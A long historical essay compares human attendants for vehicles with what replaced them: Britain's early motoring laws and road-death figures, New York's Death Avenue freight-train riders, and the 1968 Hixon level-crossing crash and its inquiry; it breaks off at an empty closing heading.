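The Motor Car Act 1903, in force from January 1904, required owners to register their cars and display a number. Drivers needed a licence, which cost five shillings and involved no test. The Act raised the general speed limit to 20 mph and created an offence of reckless driving. It also allowed a 10 mph limit in particular places if the local authority applied for one. A regulation for Berkshire in The Gazette (1924), the government's official journal, shows that this power was still in use two decades later.

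Number plates made it easier to identify drivers who broke the law. Under the 1896 order, most drivers of light cars only had to give their name when asked, which was little use if the car did not stop. A constable took half an hour to catch Walter Arnold, who was driving at about 8 mph. At 20 mph Arnold would probably have got away, but if his car had carried a plate, the constable could have noted the number and traced the owner later.

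The Road Traffic Act 1930 required drivers to insure themselves against injuring others, since knowing whom to blame does not help an injured person much if the driver has no money. It also provided for the Highway Code, guidance for road users that the government first issued in 1931. The same Act abolished the general speed limit for cars.

The government abolished the limit because hardly anyone obeyed it. Our World in Data's *How Britain built some of the world's safest roads* (2025) quotes Herbert Morrison, then the transport minister, telling Parliament that not one member of the Lords kept to it. The article also says that the police rarely enforced speed limits before 1930. That cannot have been true everywhere, because motorists set up the Automobile Association in 1905 largely to warn one another of police speed traps.

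Road deaths did not jump after 1930. Our World in Data describes them as fairly stable through the decade and gives a range of 5,000 to 7,000 a year across the 1920s and 1930s. This is only weak evidence that speed limits made no difference, because compulsory insurance and the Highway Code arrived at about the same time as the limit was abolished. And if most people were already ignoring the limit, abolishing it would not have changed their speed much.

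Parliament soon reversed part of the change. Concern about pedestrian deaths on town streets led to the Road Traffic Act 1934, which introduced a 30 mph limit in built-up areas and a driving test for new drivers, both from 1935. People who already drove never had to take the test.

### Deaths per person and per mile

The national series of road deaths starts only in 1926, thirty years after the law stopped requiring a walking attendant for light vehicles, so it cannot show what happened immediately after the repeal. The Department for Transport's *Facts on Road Fatalities* (2015) gives 4,886 deaths in Great Britain in 1926, a wartime peak of 9,169 in 1941 and a peacetime peak of almost 8,000 in 1966 (the usual figure is 7,985). The latest total, for 2025, is 1,538. Highways' *Official figures show patchy progress road safety* reports that this is the lowest on record outside the years of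 the Covid pandemic. A figure of 1,556 also circulates because the Department for Transport published *Reported road casualties Great Britain provisional results 2025* before the final count.

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 people | Billion vehicle miles | Deaths per billion vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 4,886 | 11 | No estimate | Unknown |
| 1941 | 9,169 | 20 | No estimate | Unknown |
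| 1950 | About 5,000 | 10 | About 45 | 111 |
| 1966 | Almost 8,000 | 15 | More than 90 | Under 90 |
| 2013 | 1,713 | 3 | 303.7 | 5.6 |
| 2025 | 1,538 | 2 | 342.6 | 4.5 |

The deaths per person use round populations for Great Britain, from about 44 million in 1926 to about 68 million in 2025.

Great Britain had about 4.5 road deaths per billion vehicle miles in 2025, down from about 5.6 in 2013. The 2025 rate is 1,538 deaths divided by 342.6 billion miles of motor traffic, the estimate in the Department for Transport's *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain 2025*. The 2013 rate is 1,713 deaths divided by 303.7 billion miles.

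The figures for 1950 and 1966 are rougher. Our World in Data gives the 1950 rate as 111 deaths per billion miles and says that deaths rose by just over half by 1966. That implies about 5,000 deaths in 1950 and about 45 billion miles travelled (5,000 ÷ 111 ≈ 45). The distance more than doubled by 1966, to over 90 billion miles, so the rate that year was below about 89 deaths per billion miles (8,000 ÷ 90). The number of vehicles almost tripled over the same period, so deaths per vehicle fell by nearly half (1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5).

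Between 1950 and 1966, the risk of death per mile driven fell by at least a fifth, but the average person's yearly risk of dying on the road rose by about half. The invented town with its motor wagons showed the same pattern.

The 1950 rate may be too low. The Department for Transport says that motor traffic grew tenfold between 1949 and 2013, which implies only about 30 billion miles in 1949. The 1950 rate uses a higher mileage, probably because it includes bicycles, which made up a large part of traffic at the time. Counting only motor vehicles would raise the 1950 rate to around 160 and make the fall since then larger. The department also changed how it estimated traffic in 1995, so figures from before and after are not strictly comparable, but a change of method could hardly account for a fall of more than twentyfold.

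Official traffic figures begin in 1949, so they cannot be used to calculate deaths per mile for earlier years. Our World in Data compares the present with the period between the wars and reports about a quarter of the deaths with 16 times as many vehicles. Deaths per vehicle would then have fallen to about one sixty-fourth of the earlier level (¼ × 1/16), but this is only a rough guide because the article does not give its base year. No useful rate can be calculated for 1896, when there were so few cars that one death more or less would have changed it greatly. The risk per mile may have risen in the first years after the repeal, as thousands of beginners started driving, before it began to fall.

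### The blackout and the people on foot

The wartime peak gives some indication of how much the lamps mattered. During the blackout the government turned off the street lights and severely restricted headlights, and deaths rose, especially among pedestrians, although petrol rationing must have reduced driving. Our World in Data quotes the King's surgeon, who wrote in the British Medical Journal in 1939 that the blackout was killing 600 Britons a month. The annual totals suggest a smaller effect over the longer run, with deaths in 1941 about 2,200 to 4,200 above the pre-war range, or roughly 180 to 350 a month. The war changed much else about the roads, but no other episode comes as close to a test of one of the 1896 replacements.

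People outside the vehicle matter most in judging the repeal, because the walking attendant was there to protect them. Pedestrians still face a higher risk than car occupants. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025) gives 26.4 pedestrian deaths per billion miles walked in 2024, compared with 2.7 car occupant deaths per billion miles travelled by cars. Pedestrians made up 26 percent of road deaths, and very few other people died in collisions with pedestrians.

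Pedestrian deaths have fallen, however, from about 1,600 in 1990 to about 400 a year, according to Our World in Data. The Department for Transport found that deaths per mile walked fell by 30 percent between 2014 and 2024, so the decline in that decade was not simply a result of people walking less or keeping their children indoors. Those changes could still explain the earlier decline.

Deaths are also only part of the harm. They fell by 4 percent in 2025, but Highways reports that the number of people killed or seriously injured rose by 1.5 percent, to 29,918. People don't have to report every injury to the police, and the department has long known that the police miss many of the less serious ones, so comparisons over long periods are less reliable for injuries than for deaths.

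### What brought deaths down

Most of the fall in road deaths came after 1966, from measures that had little to do with the walking attendant's job. Parliament set a legal blood alcohol limit for drivers in 1967, and the police began using breath tests. The Department for Transport counts 1,640 drink-drive deaths in 1979, the first year of detailed records, and 230 in 2012. Motorways kept pedestrians away from fast traffic and separated vehicles going in opposite directions. Front seat belts became compulsory in 1983, and from the late 1990s published crash tests gave manufacturers a reason to build cars that protected their occupants.

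No one has determined very precisely how much each of these measures contributed. The department also lists better trauma care, driver education and recessions, which coincided with two of the sharpest falls since 1979. Regular inspections of cars for faults may have had little effect. Britain has required them since 1960, but Our World in Data cites a Norwegian experiment in which routine inspections made no difference to crash rates. Mechanical defects cause only 1 to 2 percent of British crashes, which might mean that the inspections work or that modern cars rarely need them.

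### Would keeping the walker have saved lives?

Britain stopped requiring a person to walk in front of light vehicles, and decades later those vehicles were killing thousands of people a year. Keeping the requirement would very probably have prevented most of those deaths, but only by limiting cars to walking pace, which would have prevented most of the driving.

Such a rule would have prevented journeys people wanted to make, and some of the people saved by motor ambulances and doctors' cars would have died. Horses, which also killed people, would have gone on pulling the carts and cabs that motor vehicles replaced. The national series starts in 1926, too late to show how many deaths the change from horses to motors prevented, so nobody can subtract them from the total.

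The walker would also have been badly suited to the dangers of later traffic. His main task was to keep horses calm, and horses gradually disappeared from the roads. A person walking ahead of a car could not have judged whether its driver was drunk.

A fairer criticism of the 1896 repeal is that Parliament was slow to add other safeguards. A driving test and a lower speed limit in towns needed no new technology. Members were already discussing different speeds for town and country in July 1896, and Driscoll's death three weeks later showed that an almost untrained person could be in charge of a car. Yet neither the test nor the 30 mph limit took effect until 39 years after the repeal. Deaths did not fall dramatically then, so any estimate of the lives lost through the delay would be unreliable. But the later evidence on speed is fairly strong. Our World in Data cites a study of 40 European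 cities, which found that 20 mph limits reduced the rate of deaths by 37 percent. An earlier limit in British towns would probably have saved some lives if the police had enforced it.

In 1953 Britain brought back people on foot to stop traffic when it introduced school crossing wardens, known as lollipop men and women after the round signs they carry. They step into the road so that children can cross. Our World in Data lists them among measures with mixed evidence. Wardens take much less labor and delay traffic less than an attendant walking ahead of each vehicle, because one warden can stop every car at a busy crossing and cars need to slow down only there.

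## The riders who led freight trains through Manhattan, 1850s to 1941

For about ninety years, a man on horseback rode ahead of the freight trains that ran down the middle of avenues on Manhattan's West Side, carrying a red flag by day and a red lantern by night. Britain dropped its flag requirement in 1878, but New York's riders worked until 1941, when the last trains left the street.

The line belonged to the Hudson River Railroad, which became part of the New York Central in 1869. In 1847 the city let the company lay tracks along Eleventh Avenue, Tenth Avenue and West Street as far south as Canal Street. Much of the route was then on the edge of town. Ingraham's 1911 appeal ruling on the company's rights, *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. City of New York*, notes that the city had not yet opened Eleventh Avenue north of Forty-eighth Street. Tenements and factories later filled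 in around the tracks. Newspaper reports collected in Popik's *Death Avenue; Slaughter on Tenth Avenue* show that by the 1890s New Yorkers were calling the route "Death Avenue", a nickname previously used for Fourth Avenue.

### Who required the rider?

Popular histories usually trace the riders to a city ordinance of the 1850s. The High Line, the organisation that runs the park on the railroad's later viaduct, gives this version, and the local history site RIHS adds that the ordinance limited the trains to 6 mph. Neither quotes the ordinance or gives its exact date.

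The rule requiring riders probably did not come from the 1847 ordinance that first admitted the railroad. The terms Ingraham recites required the company to pave and repair the roadway around its tracks, follow the grade of the street and run its locomotives no further south than Thirtieth Street, but none required a rider. According to *Railway Franchises of New York City*, a history of the city's grants to railways, the ordinance also left the company subject "at all times" to any regulations the Common Council later made for the convenience of street traffic. The council could therefore have ordered a rider in the 1850s without amending the grant.

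In March 1897 The City Record, New York's official journal, printed a compilation meant to contain every general ordinance in force. Its article on railroads covers lamps, conductors, heating and even notices about transfer tickets, but it contains no order requiring riders. It does set a 6 mph limit for "dummy" engines (small steam engines enclosed to look like ordinary cars so they would not frighten horses) hauling freight at night over another company's tracks on West Street. Popular accounts may have taken their speed limit from this rule. The compilers might have left out an order addressed to a single railroad, so the omission does not prove that the council never required riders.

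There is better evidence that the riders existed. *Historical High Line*, a New York Times article (Subramanian, 2006), dates them from 1850. By about 1851 a man on horseback rode ahead of the dummy engine south of Thirty-fourth Street, blowing a horn to announce it. *Hell, Death, and Urban Politics* (Varga) describes the riders as paid by the railroad and as its only concession to public safety, which sounds more like company policy than obedience to a law. The riders started in about 1850, and the city may well have ordered them, but the order has not been found. If the railroad sent them by choice, they were not strictly the result of an attendance rule, although the effect on the street would have been the same.

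### A cheap attendant for a slow train

The rider went one block ahead of the train. Blocks on these avenues are a little under ninety yards long, so at 6 mph people had about half a minute's warning, roughly what the British flagman gave. But Varga reports that trains often reached 25 mph north of Twenty-third Street, and that a single brakeman had to stop them by working hand brakes from the top of a car. At that speed the train would cover a block in about seven seconds, and a horse would have had to gallop to stay in front.

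Some trains may have had no rider for part of the way. Subramanian says the men rode a two-mile stretch, but the tracks ran through the streets for more than three miles. Varga, though, describes the riders as a familiar sight in Hell's Kitchen, the neighbourhood around the northern part of the route. Trains may therefore have killed some people on stretches where nobody was riding ahead, and none of the death counts separates those cases.

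The riders cost the railroad little. Subramanian says there were twelve, often recruited from the countryside. A 1930 New York Times article, quoted by the photograph archive Shorpy, put the number at eight, with twenty-four horses. One rider could lead a train of fourteen loaded cars, so his wages added very little to the cost of each load, whereas the British law required a walker for even a two-seat car. The railroad also had much less to gain from higher speeds than a motorist did, since its trains covered only the last few miles of a journey from Albany. The low cost and the small gain from speed probably explain why the riders lasted so long.

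After an accident, Varga writes, people often accused the riders of lax work, and neighbourhood boys threw rocks at them. But in 1934 a local apartment house's newsletter praised the horses' calm and reported that the men amused passers-by with the different ways they waved their lanterns.

### How trains killed people despite the warning

A flag a block ahead of the engine helps someone about to cross in front of it, but not a person standing beside the tenth car. The High Line describes trains a block long that ran through the cross streets, and a fourteen-car train would have been nearer two blocks. When a train stopped across a street, people on foot had to wait, walk around it or climb between the cars.

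On 25 September 1908, seven-year-old Seth Low Hascamp was on his way to school with friends when a stopped train blocked their path on Eleventh Avenue. According to witnesses, he was climbing across the coupling between two cars when the train started, threw him onto the tracks and cut him in two. The law already banned trains from stopping on the avenue, to prevent such accidents. Varga recounts that the coroner's inquest nevertheless cleared the engineer and crew and blamed the boy's "own negligence".

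A more attentive rider would probably not have saved Hascamp, who knew the train was there but not when it would move. The rider was poorly placed to warn him, because the rider faced forward and the danger was somewhere along the train behind. Someone walking beside the cars might have stopped the boy, but a long train would have needed several people to do this. Reliably keeping trains from standing in the avenue would also have helped, but the existing ban evidently failed to do so.

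Poor light was another problem. Henry Shroeder, secretary of the Track Removal Association, said that many of the children who died were crossing late on winter afternoons, carrying dinners to their fathers at work. A lantern should have helped if the child saw it and understood that a train was following. Shroeder was campaigning against the tracks and had good reason to emphasize children on errands, but trains also killed and injured many adults.

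The city had stricter rules for its northern wards, across the Harlem River. The City Record reprints an 1882 ordinance that required railroads there to put gates at every street crossing. A "sober, careful and experienced" man had to close them at least a minute before a train came, and no train could stand across a street for more than five minutes. Unlike a rider, a closed gate keeps people back until the last car has passed. But gates would have been of limited use on Eleventh Avenue, where the tracks ran along the street and people could step onto them anywhere.

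### Counting the dead on Death Avenue

Varga writes that no reliable statistics on the accidents exist. Several organisations did publish figures, however, and some are more believable than others.

| Who made the count | What they counted | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Municipal Research, 1908 | 436 deaths since 1852 | About 8 |
| New York Times, 1908 | Almost 200 deaths in ten years, mostly children | About 20 |
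| League to End Death Avenue, 1910 | 548 deaths and 1,574 injuries "over the years" | About 9, if counted from 1852 |
| Public Service Commission, 1910 | 21 deaths in three years | 7 |

The High Line gives both of the 1908 figures. The newspaper's number probably came from the campaign to remove the tracks, because Shroeder claimed that autumn that trains had killed 198 children in ten years. His organisation soon became the League to End Death Avenue, and *Look inside The Cortland*, a property article that cites the New York Times, attributes the figures of 548 and 1,574 to the League. The Public Service Commission's count, which Popik reproduces from a July 1910 newspaper, covers the New York Central tracks on Tenth, Eleventh and Twelfth Avenues from mid-1907 to mid-1910.

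These numbers cannot all be right. The league's total is 112 higher than the bureau's total from two years earlier. If both were accurate counts of the same deaths, trains would have killed 56 people a year in between, but the commission found seven a year. The league must have included deaths that the bureau left out, or estimated them. Shroeder's figure is also hard to reconcile with the commission's, since it implies that trains killed nearly three times as many children each year as they did people of all ages shortly afterwards. The accounts also disagree on injuries. In 1895 the Boston Daily Globe said the trains killed or injured over 100 people a year, but the league's totals average fewer than 40 a year from 1852.

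The commission's figure is the most trustworthy for its period. The commission specified the streets and dates, and it had no obvious motive to play down the danger, since it had begun proceedings to remove the tracks in 1907. The figure covers only three years, but it is close to the bureau's long-run average of about eight deaths a year. Seven or eight deaths a year is still a serious toll for a few miles of track, so the lower figure does not make the campaigners wrong about the hazard.

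The commission also reported that streetcars on Third Avenue had killed 39 people over the same three years, almost twice as many. The freight trains were not necessarily safer, because Third Avenue had far more cars and probably far more people crossing in front of them. A fair comparison would need deaths per train or streetcar, or per person crossing the tracks, but the newspaper report doesn't give the number of cars or people on Third Avenue.

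These counts don't show whether the riders saved lives. That would require figures for the same avenue, or a similar one, without riders, and the riders were there almost from the start. The closest thing to a change in conditions came in 1867, when, according to Subramanian, steam engines replaced the horses that had pulled freight cars south of Thirtieth Street. But traffic and speed both rose, so even good records from before and after would be little help in judging the riders' effect. The death counts also reflect only failed warnings, since nobody recorded the times a carter saw the flag and pulled his horse aside. The riders probably prevented some collisions, especially with wagons, but nobody can estimate how many.

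### Sixty years of trying to move the tracks

A state senator said in 1866 that steam trains on the city's streets were an evil that "must be speedily abated". The railroad on Fourth Avenue showed one solution in the 1870s by putting its tracks below street level. But on the West Side, the city and the railroad argued over who would pay, what would replace the line and who owned the right to be there.

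In 1906 the legislature passed a law, sponsored by Senator Martin Saxe, that gave officials a year to agree on a plan with the railroad, after which they were to condemn its right to run trains on the street. Saxe said that news of another death on Eleventh Avenue, which arrived on the evening of the committee debate, had won over his colleagues. But he represented the wealthier Upper West Side, and Varga traces the bill to residents who wanted the tracks away from Riverside Park. The deadline of 1 May 1908 passed with the trains still running. Hascamp died less than five months later, and schoolchildren marched up Eleventh Avenue in protest after the inquest.

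In 1909 the city gave the railroad thirty days to take up its tracks. The company went to court and won, and the state's highest court upheld the result in 1911. Bartlett (1911), in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. City of New York*, held that the right to use the streets came from the state, so only the legislature could take it away. The company's lawyers had conceded that conditions on the streets were bad. Chief Judge Cullen agreed with the ruling and added that the legislature could regulate the line to remove the "constant menace and danger to life".

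The remaining obstacles to removing the tracks were engineering and money. Ernest Moore, a city engineer, reported in 1910 that rock under the avenue ruled out a buried line, and he recommended a four-track elevated one. In 1916 the president of the Board of Aldermen said that opponents of the tracks did not want the railroad to "stick up the city" as the price of removing them. The city could not just close the line either, because much of its food arrived on it.

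The city, the state and the railroad finally agreed on the West Side Improvement in 1929. The project cost more than $150 million, eliminated 105 street-level crossings and extended Riverside Park. Its elevated line, now known as the High Line, opened in 1934 and ran through the upper floors of factories and warehouses so that trains could load there. Some freight still travelled at street level, so riders continued to lead trains. A 1930s film, described in Untapped New York's *Video of The West Side Cowboys*, shows one leading a train along Tenth Avenue with the finished viaduct in place.

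George Hayde made the last ride in March 1941, leading fourteen cars of oranges along Tenth Avenue. *New York City's Cowboys* (2017) gives his horse's name as Cyclone. Untapped New York dates the ride to 29 March, while other accounts give 24 March.

Separating the trains from the public gave more protection than the riders' warnings had. On an elevated line, a child cannot cut between two cars on the way to school, and a person on the street below does not have to see a lantern or judge a train's speed. The protection does not depend on an attendant staying alert or a train crew obeying a speed limit. But the separation was expensive and slow to arrange. It worked because the trains followed a fixed route, and a city could not build a viaduct for every machine that goes wherever its user wants.

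Moving the trains onto the High Line did not keep freight off the streets for good either. Trucks gradually took the railroad's business, and the last train on the High Line, in 1980, carried three carloads of frozen turkeys. A full account of the change would therefore have to include the people trucks killed on the same avenues, but the histories of the line include deaths only up to the time the trains left the street.

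## Level crossing keepers and the Hixon crash of 1968

From 1845, British law required a gate and a keeper at every public level crossing, where a road crosses a railway at the same height. In 1957 Parliament let the transport minister lift the rule at individual crossings, and automatic barriers began to replace the keepers in 1961. In January 1968, six months after the keeper left the crossing at Hixon in Staffordshire, an express train hit a huge road transporter there and eleven people died.

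The fullest account of the change is the Ministry of Transport's *Report of the Public Inquiry into the Accident at Hixon Level Crossing* (1968). The barrister Brian Gibbens, advised by two technical assessors, wrote it after hearing 63 witnesses over 41 days. It covers automatic crossings in general as well as the crash.

### Why Britain stopped requiring keepers

The Railway Clauses Consolidation Act 1845 required railways to put "good and sufficient" gates at each public crossing and to employ someone to work them. Trains had priority because they took so long to stop. The gates normally stood closed across the road, but as road traffic grew, the government let nearly every busy crossing keep them closed across the railway instead. Apart from a 1954 Act that allowed lifting barriers in place of gates, the rule remained almost unchanged for 112 years.

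At most crossings, an interlock connected the gates to the railway signals, so the keeper had to shut the gates against the road before the signals could show clear. If a cart had broken down on the tracks, the keeper could see it and leave the signals at danger. But 514 of the about 2,500 public crossings in 1966 had gates without an interlock. If a cart got stuck on the line at one of these, the keeper could do little more than wave a hand signal at the train.

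The keeper had to finish all this before the train came so close that its driver would have to start braking. A passenger train therefore kept the gates shut for at least three or four minutes on average, and a slow freight train for five or six. A second train from the other direction could double the wait. By the 1950s, with far more vehicles on the roads, the ministry considered these delays unacceptable.

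Keepers had also become expensive. Wages had risen, working hours had fallen, and the busiest crossings needed three shifts a day, so manning some crossings cost more than £3,000 a year. The railways had trouble filling the posts too. Gibbens described the job as "unattractive and tedious", though it needed someone responsible. Bainbridge later made a similar point about operators of automated plants. A senior railway engineer told the inquiry that the shortage of keepers had disappeared once the railways closed many of their lines in the 1960s.

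Nobody claimed that crossings with attendants were unsafe. In September 1956 Colonel G. R. S. Wilson, the chief inspecting officer of railways, wrote to a colleague who was about to study crossings abroad. If safety were the only question, he said, "we should be content to leave things as they are". But the cost of attendants had risen up to tenfold in some places.

The colleague, Colonel Denis McMullen, led a group to France, Belgium and the Netherlands and came back convinced that automatic barriers would be safe in Britain. His group pointed out that a heavy wooden gate could stop a horse and cart, but a motor vehicle could smash through it. The gate was now useful mainly because drivers could see it, and a light barrier with reflecting stripes would be just as visible. The group also wanted the public to accept that people must protect themselves from trains, as they already did from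 road traffic.

The British Transport Commission Act 1957 let the minister exempt a crossing from the 1845 rule by order and specify the equipment that would replace the keeper. The ministry could therefore adjust the rules as it learned, unlike the officials who administered the Locomotive Acts. At first it accepted only crossings with no more than 1,000 motor vehicles a day and trains no faster than 60 mph. The keeper had to stay at each crossing until an inspector approved the new equipment.

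This was an early form of staged withdrawal, reducing human supervision step by step as a system builds a record of safe operation. But most of that safety record came from abroad. When the ministry relaxed its limits in September 1963, Britain had at most six automatic crossings. It had 205 by the end of 1967, and British Railways, the state railway, wanted to convert another 1,500.

### How an automatic half-barrier works

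The train starts the sequence by pressing a treadle beside the track. It also completes an electric circuit through the rails, in case the treadle fails. Engineers place this trigger where the fastest train allowed on the line is 24 seconds from the crossing.

| Seconds after the trigger | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Red lights flash and bells ring |
| 8 | The barriers begin to fall |
| 16 | The barriers are down |
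| 24 | The fastest train arrives |

A slower train might take up to 64 seconds. The barriers rise as soon as the last carriage has passed.

Each barrier blocks only the side of the road on which drivers approach, so a vehicle already on the crossing can still leave, but an impatient driver can also weave around the lowered barriers, which the report calls zig-zagging. The designers hoped to prevent this by keeping the wait short, so that drivers would learn that a lowered barrier meant a train was about to appear. The short wait also reduced delays, and the ministry calculated that automatic barriers would cut the time vehicles lost at four crossings by 90 to 95 percent.

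The automatic equipment at Hixon warned road users, as keepers had, but nobody checked that the crossing was clear before a train reached it. The 24 seconds' warning was too short for such a check. Trains triggered the warning 1,000 yards from the crossing, and a 400-ton train at the line's limit of 85 mph needed 1,520 yards to stop. The barriers were therefore not connected to the signals, and the train driver had no warning of anything on the tracks.

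The barriers were fail-safe, meaning that a fault should leave the system in its safer state. They needed power to stay up and fell under their own weight without it. This protected road users if the barriers failed, but it did not protect a train from a lorry that had broken down on the crossing.

For slow or stranded vehicles, the designers relied on a telephone to the nearest signal box. If a driver rang before taking a heavy load across, the signalman could keep trains away until the driver rang again from the far side. British Railways' old rule book had required the crossing keeper to get the signalman's permission by telephone before letting a traction engine or other heavy vehicle across. Without a keeper, the vehicle's driver had to know to make the call.

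### Why the transporter could not clear the crossing

The transporter at Hixon was 148 feet long, and the distance from the first barrier to the furthest rail was 30 feet, so it had to travel 178 feet from the barrier before its tail was clear. At 2 mph (2.93 feet per second), that takes about 61 seconds. In 24 seconds it would have moved only 70 feet.

The transporter needed to travel at about 5 mph to clear the crossing in time (178 feet in 24 seconds, or 7.4 feet per second). The report gives more than 6 mph, which may include a margin.

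A train at full speed would hit the transporter if it reached the trigger within 37 seconds after the transporter passed the barrier (61 − 24). Hixon had an average of 26 trains a day in a February 1968 count. If they all ran at full speed and came at random times, about one in 90 such transporter journeys would end in a collision (86,400 seconds in a day ÷ (26 × 37)). Six other exceptional loads had crossed safely in the previous two months. Even if they had all been as long and slow as this one, all six would probably have crossed safely.

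The problem was not confined to giant loads. An ordinary 55-foot lorry crawling across at 2 mph in first gear needed 30 seconds.

### The crash on 6 January 1968

The transporter was carrying a 120-ton transformer from the English Electric works at Stafford to a depot on an old airfield at Hixon, seven miles away. It had a tractor at each end and a crew of five, and a police car escorted it. The leading driver, Brindley Groves, had worked for the haulage firm Robert Wynn and Sons for 20 years, but he had never been to Hixon or driven over an automatic crossing.

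Groves was worried about the electric wires above the railway. A sign limited loads to 16 feet 6 inches, and his was three inches over. The crew could have lowered it, but hauliers knew the wires usually hung well above the stated limit. Instead, Groves slowed to about 2 mph so his crew could judge the gap by eye. If the gap had been too small, the transporter would have had to stop on the tracks while they lowered the load.

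The police car had already crossed, and the transformer was over the tracks, when an express from Manchester with about 300 passengers triggered the crossing. The lights flashed and a barrier came down on the load. Groves accelerated, and so did Alan Illsley in the rear tractor, although this took Illsley into the path of the train. Because they accelerated, the train hit only the last seven or eight feet of the transformer, at about 75 mph. Three railwaymen in the locomotive and eight passengers died, and 45 people were injured. The transporter's crew was unhurt.

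A telephone call would have prevented the crash. A notice by the road told drivers to ring the signalman in an emergency or before crossing with "exceptional or heavy loads or cattle", but nobody with the transporter noticed it. The ministry's traffic engineers had emphasised the notice's first two and last two words, so a driver glancing at it would read only an instruction to phone in an emergency. It also stood at a shallow angle to the road. Gibbens doubted a better notice would have helped, because he thought Groves was not anxious about trains and would have ignored it.

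Groves told the inquiry he had assumed something in the mechanism would stop a train while his load was on the crossing. At an old crossing with an interlock and an alert keeper, he would have been largely right. He also said he had felt the police were looking after him. But the two constables, who had joined the local motor patrol five days earlier, did not know about the telephone or how soon a train could arrive. They were there to manage road traffic and left the crossing to Groves.

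Hardly anyone used the telephone for its intended purpose. The signalmen testified that nobody had rung them about a heavy load at Hixon. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence of another Wynn's driver, who had asked his police escort to ring about the wires a month before the crash.

### The warning from Leominster

Wynn's had nearly lost a vehicle in the same way fourteen months earlier. On 8 November 1966 one of its lorries, carrying a crane of more than 15 tons, grounded on an automatic crossing at Leominster with an express approaching. The driver, James Horton, revved the engine and got the lorry clear just before the train passed behind him.

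The company wrote to British Railways that trains reached these crossings seconds after the lights came on and that nobody could stop them. British Railways replied that it had considered the risk of a vehicle getting stuck and found it too remote to take seriously. It said the hazard "was of your firm's making", and did not mention that drivers of heavy loads should telephone first. Gibbens called the reply "remarkable for its arrogance and lack of insight", and thought a proper answer would in all probability have prevented the Hixon crash.

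Wynn's directors took offence at the letter and dropped the matter. They did not warn their drivers about automatic crossings, not even about the danger of getting stuck. One director said they had worried only about vehicles that stopped on the tracks and had never thought of one that kept moving, but too slowly. Gibbens found that their failure to act was the main factor in the disaster, though he also blamed Groves for not thinking about trains.

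He divided the rest of the blame widely. British Railways had known about slow vehicles since 1964 but had not written to the main haulage companies. The ministry had sent the Chief Constable of Staffordshire its technical requirements, with the telephone procedure on the sixth page, but the Chief Constable read only the covering letter and a summary that didn't mention the telephone.

Within the ministry, the railway inspectors knew how quickly trains arrived, and the division that approved routes for exceptional loads knew how long and slow the loads were. A senior official testified that the two facts "had to come together in one person's mind". In 1966 the routes division had considered warning hauliers about automatic crossings, but decided that the danger was obvious. Drivers could not tell from seeing the barriers that they might have only 24 seconds to get clear.

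A keeper at Hixon would have known that a train was due and seen the transporter coming. The keeper would easily have recognised the danger and very probably have stopped the transporter.

### Beckingham and the second train

Three months later, on 16 April 1968, a car was waiting at an automatic crossing at Beckingham while a goods train passed. The lights went out, the barriers rose and the driver started across. The lights and bells then came on again because an express was approaching on the other track. The car stalled, and its starter was broken. The driver got out and tried to push it, but the express hit it. The report gives the number of deaths as five in one place, but it describes six people dying, the driver and five passengers.

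The equipment had worked as its designers intended. If a second train reached its trigger while the barriers were still down for the first, the barriers stayed down. If it reached the trigger just after the barriers had started to rise, they went all the way up before a shortened warning began, as little as 18 seconds before the train arrived. A sign at the crossings made this more dangerous. It said that another train was coming if the lights continued to flash, so a driver who saw them go out would naturally conclude that no train was coming.

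An attentive keeper would have kept the gates shut for both trains. The automatic equipment could have done the same only if its trigger had been further from the crossing, but the designers had placed it close to reduce delay.

### Were automatic crossings more dangerous?

Senior officials told the inquiry that automatic crossings were at least as safe as manned ones. Gibbens thought the statistics seemed to support this, but his own figures are weak evidence for the claim.

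Accidents at manned crossings in Britain killed an average of eight people a year between 1961 and 1967, in about 130 accidents a year. There were about 3,400 such crossings on average, so one person died each year for every 425 crossings. One person died at automatic crossings from 1964 to 1967, over 400 crossing-years (the sum of the crossings in use each year, 15 + 56 + 124 + 205). The manned rate would give 0.9 deaths over the same number of crossing-years. The two death rates were about equal before Hixon, but the automatic record was far too short to reveal a rare disaster. The accidents at Hixon and Beckingham then killed at least 16 people in under four months.

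Longer experience elsewhere was less favourable. Between 1964 and 1967, an average of 23 people a year died at about 3,300 automatic crossings in seven European countries, including Britain. This death rate was about three times the British rate for manned crossings, although roads and driving habits differed between countries.

The Dutch figures avoid that problem because they compare both types in one country. From 1964 to 1966, trains hit something 6.1 times a year per 100 automatic crossings, compared with fewer than two times per 100 manned crossings with full barriers. The Ministry of Transport report attributes the difference to traffic. Continental railways measured traffic by multiplying daily trains by daily road vehicles. The result was about 23,000 at Hixon (26 × 870) and more than three million at some Dutch automatic crossings.

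Heavier traffic surely explains part of the gap. If collisions rise in proportion to this measure, the automatic crossings would need at least three times the traffic of the manned ones to explain all of it. The report has no traffic figures for the manned crossings, so nobody can check this from its evidence. Colin Buchanan, a professor of transport who gave evidence, suspected that manned crossings would prove somewhat safer if the people using them could be counted. He still considered the automatic ones acceptable with some changes.

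Up to April 1968, trains had collided with vehicles eight times at British automatic crossings. Drivers who weaved around the barriers caused five of the collisions, and faulty equipment caused none. Between 1964 and 1967, however, the railways recorded 19 dangerous equipment failures in which road users got no warning.

| Cause | Failures without any warning, 1964 to 1967 |
|---|---|
| Rusty rails | 7 |
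| Faulty track relays | 3 |
| Faulty local button | 2 |
| Both flashing lights out | 2 |
| Earth fault | 1 |
| Error in the controls | 1 |
| Stones from the track bed on the rails | 1 |
| Equipment under repair | 1 |
| Malicious interference | 1 |

A train is detected when it completes an electric circuit through the rails, and rust can weaken the contact. If the contact is poor and there is no working treadle, the equipment does not detect the train and the barriers stay up. The fail-safe design protected against a loss of power but not against an undetected train. Hixon had two treadles as well as the circuit, and Gibbens recommended this kind of duplication everywhere.

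Another 152 failures were partial, such as when the lights flashed but the barriers stayed up. The most common causes from 1964 to 1966 were track relays (21), electrical contactors (17) and bells (16). Partial failures rose from 22 in 1964 to 55 in 1967, but the number of crossings rose much faster. Failures in which the crossing gave no warning fell from eight in 1966 to three in 1967, so the equipment was probably becoming more reliable.

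### What changed after the inquiry

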